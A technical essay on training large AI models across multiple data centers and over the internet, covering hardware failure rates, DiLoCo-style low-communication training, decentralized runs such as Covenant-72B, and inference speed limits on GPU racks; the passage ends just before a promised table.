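Hardware failures are the most serious omission. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure every 49 seconds. Meta's fault-tolerant method stops every replica for about three minutes after each failure, so this cluster would hardly train at all. To keep the lost time below 5%, the other sites could stop for only about 2.4 seconds per failure, or half a step. A single site with 3.7 million GPUs would face the same problem, so failures are more a reason to doubt synchronous runs of this size than to prefer one site.

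Long cables can also fail. If they link the sites in a ring, one cut still leaves the sites connected in a line, but a second cut would divide them.

The power supply has no margin either. The spare capacities of the 23 plants add up to 10,031 megawatts, almost exactly what the run needs. These capacities are yearly averages, and the grid may need several of the plants at once during a heat wave. The developer could then reduce the affected sites' shares of the batch, but that would slow the run.

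The cost estimate includes switches but not long-distance transceivers. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, each link needs 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, more than eight times as much as the rest of the network. That is only 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and racks, so the conclusion that the network is affordable still holds.

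Permits may take longer to arrange than financing. Epoch AI notes that the cable would cross several states, and each site would have its own regulators and need its own skilled workers. The design avoids one enormous grid connection but requires 23 smaller projects to finish at about the same time.

### Meta's runs across buildings

Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings since Llama 4. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.3% of the traffic in these runs passes between buildings. Only data parallelism uses the links between buildings.

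Between buildings, 99% of messages arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Light travels at most 17 kilometers through fiber in 85 microseconds, so the buildings can be no farther apart than that, and these runs show that synchronous training works across a campus or a metropolitan area. Li and colleagues describe GPU utilization as high but give no figure.

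The researchers tested longer distances by connecting clusters of H100 GPUs through spools holding up to 500 kilometers of fiber. They also switched off up to 44 of the 48 links between two clusters, which raised oversubscription from 1:1.33 to 1:16. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters ran on 128 of these GPUs. An ordinary model with 17 billion parameters ran on 64 GPUs in a separate research cluster, where software limited the bandwidth. For larger systems, the researchers used a simulator that tracks individual data packets. It reproduced one of Meta's 100,000-GPU jobs.

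### How distance lengthens a step

In the simulated 100,000-GPU job, raising the latency between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond made steps 7% longer when data parallelism used the long links and 10% longer when pipeline parallelism did. These latencies correspond to about 10 and 200 kilometers of fiber.

Distance slowed training much more when the network lost packets. At a loss rate of 2 packets in 10,000, the same increase in latency lengthened steps by 30% with data parallelism and 93% with pipeline parallelism. The standard recovery method resends the lost packet and everything sent after it, and the sender learns of the loss only after a delay that grows with distance. Li and colleagues observed more than 20 times as much packet loss between Meta's regions as within its buildings. They suggest sending some redundant data in advance so that the receiver can reconstruct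 a missing packet without waiting for it to be resent.

These results look much worse than those for the 10-gigawatt design, in which 4,800 kilometers of fiber add only 0.5% to the time of a step. This is mainly because the chips communicate differently. The design assumes one efficient exchange between 23 sites, while Meta's software shards the parameters and exchanges data separately for each block of layers. In another simulated job, on about 8,000 GPUs, each step required 62 exchanges within groups of 1,024 GPUs, and each GPU sent such small pieces that latency took up most of the time. Developers can come close to the 0.5% only if their software rarely sends data over the long links.

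A hierarchical version of sharding keeps a complete set of parameters at each site, so that only gradients have to travel between sites. In a small test with the 17-billion-parameter model, it shortened steps by 7% at 1:16 oversubscription. At milder oversubscription, it was slightly slower than ordinary sharding. It also needed more memory, which forced each GPU to process smaller pieces of the batch.

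Some methods that prevent congestion inside a cluster work badly over long links. Packet spraying, which MRC and Spectrum-X use to spread a transfer over many paths, requires the network card to track every packet in transit. One Nvidia card can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 megabytes. That limits each connection to 320 gigabits per second at a latency of 50 microseconds, and to 16 gigabits per second at 1 millisecond. In the simulations, packet spraying was better than conventional routing at the shorter distance, but up to 11% slower at the longer one when each pair of GPUs had four connections or fewer. Using more connections solves the problem as long as the cards and switches can handle them.

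### Whether data or pipeline parallelism should cross the long links

Earlier research on distant sites often recommended pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers and activations pass between sites. Tests by Li and colleagues show that whether this works better than data parallelism depends on the model and the batch size. Adding experts increases data-parallel traffic but not pipeline traffic. A larger batch increases only pipeline traffic, which also grows with the number of times the pipeline crosses the link between sites.

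For the 17-billion-parameter model, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism took similar times up to an oversubscription of about 1:4. At 1:16, with 176 text sequences per batch, steps were 28% shorter with data parallelism. The difference disappeared with 88 sequences per batch, and pipeline parallelism was faster with fewer.

The mixture-of-experts model gave the opposite result. With 128 experts and 1:16 oversubscription, pipeline parallelism cut step time by about half, because data parallelism had to send every expert's gradients.

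Large production jobs use big batches and many pipeline stages, which favors data parallelism for ordinary models. In the simulated 100,000-GPU job, pipeline parallelism was up to 6.6% slower than data parallelism, and the gap grew with the GPUs spread across more buildings. It is uncertain which method would suit the 10-gigawatt design, because its sparse model favors pipeline parallelism but its huge batch and 23 sites favor data parallelism.

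Li and colleagues also built an optimizer that searches for the best combination of these choices. It shortened training steps by up to 65% in the small tests but by only 1–8% in the simulated 100,000-GPU job. Most of the gain in the large job came from using fewer pipeline stages inside the buildings, since Meta's engineers had already chosen the right method for the links between buildings.

### Google

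Google has trained leading models across sites since at least 2023. *Gemini* reports that Google trained the largest model in the first Gemini family on pods in several data centers, with data parallelism between pods and model parallelism inside them. Google's existing network was fast enough for synchronous training. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used several sites and several clusters within each, but he did not say how many.

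The later multi-site run described in *Gemini 2.5* kept goodput high even though hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. Neither technical report gives the distances between sites. Epoch AI guesses that the Gemini 2.5 run used 2 to 20 pods in two to four nearby buildings. If so, the run provides little evidence about training across a continent.

Google's sites are well placed for something in between. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described three campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel through 50 miles of fiber.

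Google now presents training across campuses as a way around local power limits. Koley and Singh (2026) argue in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that moving data over fiber is far easier than moving electricity, so Google builds where it can find power and distributes AI work among campuses. Its new Virgo network can span several data centers. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) report in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that one Virgo network can link 134,000 chips and carry 47 petabits per second between its two halves, about eight times the capacity of a link in the 10-gigawatt design.

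Google's software can combine more than a million chips into one training cluster, which would need at least eight networks of that size. Koley and Singh describe the scaling as nearly linear, but they give no measurements from a training run with a million chips.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometers

The clearest public measurement over a long distance comes from NVIDIA. The company trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then repeated the training with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%, so training across two sites ran at 96% of the single-site speed.

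The software divided the exchange between the sites into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing. The test shows that this can hide most of a 21-millisecond round trip, but not that 300,000 GPUs would also keep 96%. With the same model and batch, a hundred times as many GPUs would finish each step's arithmetic up to a hundred times faster, but the sites would still exchange the same amount of data. The batch would have to grow with the cluster to leave enough computing time to hide the exchange.

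NVIDIA has since added support for training across several data centers to its NCCL library, so developers can use such exchanges with few changes to their software. The company also sells Spectrum-XGS, a version of its Ethernet equipment for connecting distant sites. As of August 2026, NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* recommended Spectrum-XGS for training programs that outgrow one data center.

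### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, which are also about 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In its earlier systems, all traffic used the same network between racks. Customers can now choose between the links inside a rack, the site's network and a separate long-distance network, depending on what each kind of traffic needs.

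The long-distance network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some bought years ago, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. If that figure counts each fiber in a cable separately, the ring in the 10-gigawatt design would need about six times as much fiber.

Microsoft announced the connection in November 2025, before the Wisconsin site was running. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June that the first data center there was complete. Training one model across both sites has therefore been possible only since 2026, and Microsoft's two articles contain no measurements of such a run.

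The network is useful even without such runs. Microsoft also intends to use it to send separate jobs, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to whichever site has free GPUs.

### When developers will need several sites

Epoch AI expects single sites of several gigawatts to come first, because one site is simpler to run and leaves more freedom to change training methods. Any method that works across several sites also works within one, but some methods work only within one.

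Li and colleagues write that power already forces Meta to expand across regions, and that energy and grid constraints prevent single sites from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one synchronous job. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, since Colossus 2 has enough power for about 600,000 GPUs. But Meta's largest site has only about half as much power, and its Hyperion campus is still waiting for electricity. Meta is also planning for jobs with millions of GPUs, and even one million would need about 2 gigawatts, more than any site has today.

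Microsoft's view is close to Meta's. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, told the company's news site that developers need to be able to train across regions, and that nobody had faced this problem before because nobody had reached the necessary scale. But so far the two Fairwater sites together have about 1,005 megawatts of IT power, less than Colossus 2 has alone.

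Whether to train across several sites depends mainly on how long a developer would have to wait for power at one site. A 4% slowdown, as in NVIDIA's test, wastes as much computing as two idle weeks a year, while Hyperion's first buildings could be without power for up to 27 months. A company that already has two suitable sites loses little by combining them, but it has less reason to accept the extra complexity if it can get power to a single site as fast as SpaceX did in Memphis.

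## Training across sites that synchronize rarely

Developers can let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before merging the copies. This can reduce the traffic between sites and the damage from failures, but the copies diverge between merges, which can make the final model worse.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind introduced it in *DiLoCo*. A replica in this method can be a whole site, and the chips inside it still synchronize at every step. Training repeats four operations:

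1. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer.
3. Each replica m calculates how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. An all-reduce averages these differences over the M replicas.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All replicas continue from the result.

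If the outer optimizer subtracted the average difference from θ, the new weights would be the mean of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the current one and produces much better models. The average difference is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence that the method works comes from experiments. Douillard and colleagues found that eight replicas performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

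Synchronizing every H steps reduces the bandwidth needed between sites by less than a factor of H, because the chips still have to wait while the whole model crosses the network at once. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated a 405-billion-parameter model. Ordinary data parallelism required 324 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Synchronizing every 100 steps lowered this to 34, and every 300 steps to 13.

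Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced that wait in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divide the weights into fragments and synchronize each one at a different point in the cycle of H steps. With 24 fragments and a cycle of 24 steps, one fragment crosses the network at every step. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak is up to 24 times lower. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps later. A short delay hardly affects quality.

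Streaming would greatly reduce the network capacity needed for the 10-gigawatt design with 23 sites. With 24 fragments, a link would carry 48 terabits per step instead of 1.15 petabits. It could spread that transfer over the whole 4.8 seconds, so 10 terabits per second would be enough. One pair of fibers can carry that, while the original design needs 120 pairs. The developer might then be able to lease capacity on existing cables instead of waiting for permits to bury new ones.

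### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the replicas in step, so if one fails or slows down, the others have to wait for it at the next merge. Google removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026). A central program called the syncer holds the shared version of the weights and runs only on CPUs, which Google considers much less likely to fail than a large group of AI chips.

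1. Each replica trains without pausing. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of replicas, the quorum K. In most of the experiments K was 1, so training could continue as long as one replica was working.
3. The syncer then waits a little longer for slower replicas. This grace window has to fit into the time that would otherwise go unused:

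   slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

τ is the number of steps a merge may take, which was two in the experiments.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from every replica that has reported and merges the versions. Each replica's weight in the merge is tokens × (tokens / steps).
5. The outer optimizer updates the fragment, and the syncer sends it to all replicas, which overwrite their own versions with it and continue training.

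The weighting favors replicas that have processed more data in larger batches. If a replica loses half its chips and processes half as many tokens per step, its weight falls to a quarter of its previous value.

A test with mixed hardware shows why the grace window matters. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight replicas that used two generations of TPUs. The slowest replica was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of variation in speed.

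| Rule for merging | Goodput | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the syncer usually merged the work of only one replica at a time. The model learned much less from the same data, although the chips were never idle.

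Merging M replicas also shrinks the update, because the changes that different replicas propose are almost perpendicular to one another. If each change has length R, their average has a length of only about R/√M, so with 16 replicas it is about a quarter as long as each change. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 replicas, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6 and on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

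A replica that has been away for a long time copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy one. The others keep training during the transfer, whereas Meta's FT-HSDP briefly stops every replica after a failure. Developers can add replicas temporarily when spare chips become available. In one test, increasing the number of replicas from 4 to 16 for half of the run's total compute shortened training by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary data parallelism.

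### Goodput with millions of simulated chips

The Google team estimated goodput with a simulator in which each chip fails once a year on average. When a chip fails, its whole group of chips leaves the run for a while, and reconfiguring the rest takes tens of seconds.

| Type of run | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
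| Conventional, but able to shrink around failed chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives only the 27% and 88% figures. About half of that improvement comes from letting the run shrink around failed chips, which Google already did when it trained Gemini 2.5. A fairer measure of decoupling compares the 88% with the 58% achieved by shrinking alone.

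A run with M replicas has about the same goodput as a single replica with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total reach 88% goodput, as does one replica with 150,000 chips. This is expected if a failure interrupts only the replica where it occurs.

One failure per chip per year is a pessimistic assumption, 3.4 times the rate implied by Meta's 18-minute figure and 5.7 times Epoch AI's. The 1.2 million simulated chips fail about as often as 4 million GPUs at Meta's rate or 7 million at Epoch AI's. Likewise, the column for 150,000 chips corresponds to roughly 500,000 to 900,000 GPUs. If the conventional run can also reconfigure within tens of seconds, decoupling would therefore add at most about ten percentage points of goodput at the size of today's largest sites.

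Each replica still has to recover quickly. In the 10-gigawatt design, each site has about 160,000 GPUs and would have a failure every 19 minutes at Epoch AI's rate. If each restart took ten minutes, as in Meta's tests, the site would lose roughly half its time, even though the other 22 sites kept running. The developer would have to restart faster, divide each site into several replicas, or use a method such as FT-HSDP within each site.

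### Bandwidth and physical tests

The announcement's chart also shows the required bandwidth falling from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. These figures, too, come from a simulation, which assumes a model with 5 billion parameters, eight data centers, one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo cuts the requirement 60-fold, to 3.3 gigabits per second. The rest of the reduction comes from sending four bits per number instead of 16. In a separate training test, this raised the error on held-out data by 0.09%, while sending two bits per number raised it by 32%.

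A larger model would need more bandwidth, but its steps would usually also take longer. With five-second steps, the bandwidth needed for the same 5-billion-parameter model falls to 40 gigabits per second for ordinary training and 0.17 for Decoupled DiLoCo.

The benchmark scores in the chart, 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training, come from real models. They appear to be averages over 14 text and image tests of a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The training ran on only about a thousand physical chips. To imitate a cluster of 1.2 million, the team followed a simulated record of failures, removing replicas and reducing the batch size accordingly. The test therefore measures how frequent interruptions affect learning, but not whether the software can manage a million chips.

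A separate experiment tested real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model using eight replicas in four US regions, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. Training ran about as fast as it did with the same method and all replicas in one data center, because each exchange finished within a single training step. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since a developer planning a large synchronous run would have arranged more bandwidth. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, where synchronous training lost only 4% of its speed, is a better guide to what well-connected sites can do.

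### How much quality rare synchronization costs

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism. They trained models of nine sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, with DiLoCo synchronizing every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in prediction error (loss) on held-out text, and a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
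|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A small reduction in loss can require much more compute. In these experiments, the loss of ordinary training fell as the 0.095 power of model size. Compute grows with the square of model size, so loss falls as roughly the 0.048 power of compute, and a model with 1% higher loss needs about 23% more compute to close the gap. By this measure, using eight replicas nearly doubled the compute needed at 90 million parameters but added only about 25% at 2.4 billion. With four replicas and 10 billion parameters, the increase was about 6%.

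The comparison slightly favors DiLoCo because a single replica can also use the outer optimizer, which improved its loss by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters. Matching that better baseline takes no extra compute with two replicas and about 10% more with four.

Synchronizing less often also reduces quality. When Charles and colleagues increased H, the number of steps between synchronizations, from 5 to 300, the loss rose, but it rose less for larger models. Training on 4 or 16 times as much data as usual did not noticeably change how the methods compared, although the researchers tested this only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters and with at most four replicas.

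DiLoCo works well with larger batches, an advantage unrelated to bandwidth. According to the fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 times as large with eight replicas as with ordinary training. If the same factor applied to the largest possible runs, it would raise the latency wall about 12-fold, because the wall grows with the square of the batch size.

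### Whether small tests predict frontier runs

The trend up to 2.4 billion parameters suggests that the disadvantage of using several replicas disappears in large models. Tests on two larger models support this only in part. The fitted formulas predict that four replicas will outperform ordinary training above about 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion they were still 0.3% worse, and the gap had stopped shrinking. This may be because the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for the two largest models. They describe the predictions as accurate to within a few percent, which is too coarse to tell which method is better when the two differ by a few tenths of a percent.

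Google's newer results also show roughly equal quality. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. It scored slightly lower on image tests at all three model sizes compared. However, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with it on 1.3 trillion tokens scored higher than its ordinary counterpart on both kinds of test. Differences of about a point are hard to interpret, because ordinary runs with different failure rates varied by almost as much.

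There is less evidence that this kind of training works with many replicas. Google tested up to 16, and scores were slightly lower with 16 than with eight, though the team expects larger models and more data to correct this. The 10-gigawatt design would need at least 23 replicas.

In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested a version of DiLoCo on a small open-source chatbot project and got worse results than with data parallelism. According to the Google team, the gap was already present after the initial training, and later training on conversations did not close it. After such training, the Google team's own models did about as well as the ordinary one, scoring lower on a knowledge test and higher in mathematics. Results with DiLoCo therefore depend a good deal on the details of the method and how carefully developers tune it.

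All of these models were trained with far less compute than frontier models. Training 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the 10^26 that Kaplan gives as an upper bound for most Claude models of 2026. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a simulator to estimate the overhead of training across sites that synchronize rarely, because no precise figure exists at frontier scale. An overhead of a few percent seems plausible for a handful of large, well-tuned replicas, but there is little evidence on which to base an estimate for dozens of them.

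### Training over the public internet

A company like Google owns its sites and controls the network between them. Other groups use related methods to pool chips from many owners over ordinary internet connections, which are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, with plain data parallelism, one update of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

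The largest completed run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 and at most 20 in any one round. Each was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs.

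The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged compressed updates. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update. A number took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, which made the update 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits. Participants kept a running total of whatever they left out and added it to their next update. This correction may explain why two bits per value worked here but not in Google's test, which used a simpler form of compression.

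An exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time. The paper gives a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but downloading 19 updates of two gigabytes each at that speed would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs separately.

Open participation also requires protection against faulty or dishonest contributions. In every round, a validator checked some of the updates to see whether they improved the model on small samples of text. It also checked whether an update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data, which a copied update would not do. A blockchain-based system rewarded participants for useful work.

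Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower than Llama 2, at 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models used different data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rare synchronization. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and the newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

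### Splitting the model between participants

In DiLoCo and similar methods, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that the participant with the least memory therefore limits the model's size. A machine with eight B200 GPUs costs about $50 an hour to rent, which excludes most volunteers. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead uses pipeline parallelism, so each participant holds only a few layers and can contribute a single GPU.

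In mid-2026, Macrocosmos tested this with a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centers. The GPUs were split into three replicas of 16 pipeline stages each. Compression cut the activations passed between stages from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. During the training phases, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. It spent 18% of its time synchronizing the replicas, which lowers the overall figure to roughly 53%. Cruz expects to recover most of that 18% by synchronizing a tenth as often.

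The run stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it shows that the system works but not that it can produce a good model. At 9,000 tokens per second, it would take seven years to train on 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size under the Chinchilla scaling law.

Pluralis, another company that splits models between participants, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. Its engineers had to deal with unreliable and mismatched machines as well as slow connections.

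### The gap to the frontier

When Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute estimates in the table are 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters used for each token. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in an earlier run over the internet. For comparison, the table includes the Marin project's largest model, which Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That run is open and uses donated chips, but it does not train over the internet.

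| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (internet) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Marin (not over the internet) | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | not public | not public | 10^26 |

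Covenant-72B is about 1/200 of the bound for most Claude models and about 1/600 of Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5.0. Even the Marin run, which used donated chips, is five times as large as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B fell short of this pace, since its compute is within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for earlier runs.

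For training over the internet, Epoch AI expects finding enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the computing power of a frontier data center. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same investment in AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so payment would probably attract far more computing power than volunteering. Epoch AI still thinks internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

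Adding participants also becomes less effective as the network grows. In Covenant-72B's system, each participant downloads the updates of all the others, so 1,000 participants would each have to download about two terabytes per round. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 replicas, the loss would be equivalent to a sixfold cut in compute. No experiment has come close to that many replicas, but the estimate suggests that a few large sites will use their chips much more efficiently than thousands of small ones. Companies that can afford their own data centers therefore have little reason to train over the public internet.

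## Inference and reinforcement learning

In training, all the chips work on one set of weights, so they have to exchange a lot of data. Inference doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can run thousands of separate copies, and only the chips within each copy have to communicate constantly. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because many copies generate text while a smaller group of chips updates the weights.

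### What one copy needs

A copy of the model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decode it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so decode is harder to speed up and usually takes longer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek uses ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill.

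The chips need enough memory for the weights and for the context of every request in progress. The model stores intermediate results for each token of context in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them. Davies and colleagues calculate that a request to Llama 3.1 405B with 64,000 tokens of context takes up about 16 GB. The cache for 32 such requests needs 504 GB, more than the weights need at one byte per parameter. Some other models need much less. The same study's totals imply about 4 GB for a 128,000-token request to DeepSeek-V3, compared with 32 GB for Llama.

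Memory bandwidth usually limits speed. For every token, the chips have to read the weights that the token uses and the cache of the request:

time per token = the longer of (arithmetic time, memory reading time) + communication time

With only a few users, inference uses at most 1% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a single chip's maximum speed as its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights cannot exceed a few tens of tokens per second for one user, even on the chip with the fastest external memory. Shrinking the weights to four bits raises that limit fourfold, about the same as the increase in bandwidth from Nvidia's A100 to its B200.

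### A three-trillion-parameter model on one rack

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 3 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and has 100 layers. Each parameter takes one byte, and each long request needs 10 GB of cache. The model runs on an NVL72 rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. According to Davies and colleagues, each half of a GPU has 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, so the rack has 13.8 TB of memory and can read it at 576 TB/s.

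The weights take up 3 TB, which requires at least 16 GPUs, so a single eight-GPU server can't hold them. The full rack has 10.8 TB left for caches, enough for about 1,000 long requests at once.

A single user's token uses only 100 GB of weights, but different users' tokens select different experts. If each token uses a random one-thirtieth of the experts, 100 users' tokens together use 1 − (29/30)^100, or 97%, of them, according to a formula in *Inference economics of language models*. With hundreds of users, the rack therefore reads almost the whole model at every step.

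The time the GPUs spend communicating is less certain. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, based on the fastest experimental and specialized hardware. *Inference economics of language models* assumes four exchanges per layer with Nvidia's standard software. If the rack counts as one large server, each exchange takes about 16 microseconds, plus 4 microseconds to start the next calculation.

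| | One user | 500 users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and caches read per step | 0.11 TB | 8 TB |
| Reading time | 0.19 ms | 13.9 ms |
| Communication time, fast hardware | 0.45 ms | 0.45 ms |
| Communication time, standard software | 7.9 ms | 7.9 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 120 to 1,600 | 46 to 70 |
| Tokens per second for the rack | 120 to 1,600 | 23,000 to 35,000 |

Communication limits the speed for a single user, while memory bandwidth matters more when the rack serves many users. Even for 500 users, the arithmetic would take only about 0.3 milliseconds per step. The single-user figures assume every GPU holds a slice of every expert. If each expert sits on one GPU instead, a token uses the bandwidth of only a few GPUs and takes longer.

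### Why more chips stop making one copy faster

Spreading a copy over more chips shortens the reading time, because each chip reads a smaller part of the weights. But more chips then take part in each exchange. For an ordinary model on n GPUs, *Inference economics of language models* approximates the time per token for short requests as

T = 2 × layers × exchanges per layer × ℓ × (√n − 1) + weights / (n × bandwidth)

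where ℓ is the delay between two neighboring GPUs. The number of participants in each exchange grows only with √n because the GPUs divide the weight matrices along both rows and columns.

Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits and 80 layers. With four exchanges per layer, a delay of 1 microsecond and the H100's bandwidth of 3.3 TB/s, the formula gives 155 tokens per second on 8 GPUs and 235 on 26. With 104 GPUs the speed falls back to 159, because communication now takes 5.9 of the 6.3 milliseconds per token. Setting the derivative to zero gives the fastest configuration:

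n = (weights / (bandwidth × layers × exchanges per layer × ℓ))^(2/3)

This number rises with model size, from 26 GPUs for Llama 3 70B to 42 for GPT-3, but the top speed still falls. For models with typical proportions, the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count.

Davies and colleagues are more optimistic about large groups of chips because they assume faster exchanges between chips. In their model, Llama 3.1 405B generates 86 tokens per second on 8 chips and 776 on 128, so 16 times the chips give nine times the speed. On 128 chips, exchanges take 0.57 of the 1.3 milliseconds per token. Even if reading the weights took no time, the exchanges would limit the speed to about 1,760 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require changes to the models or to how they generate text.

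Meta's measurements show the same limit in practice. Si and colleagues ran Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, on up to 16 servers and compared a standard method of exchanging data between experts with an improved one. The table gives the decode time in milliseconds for a batch size of 128.

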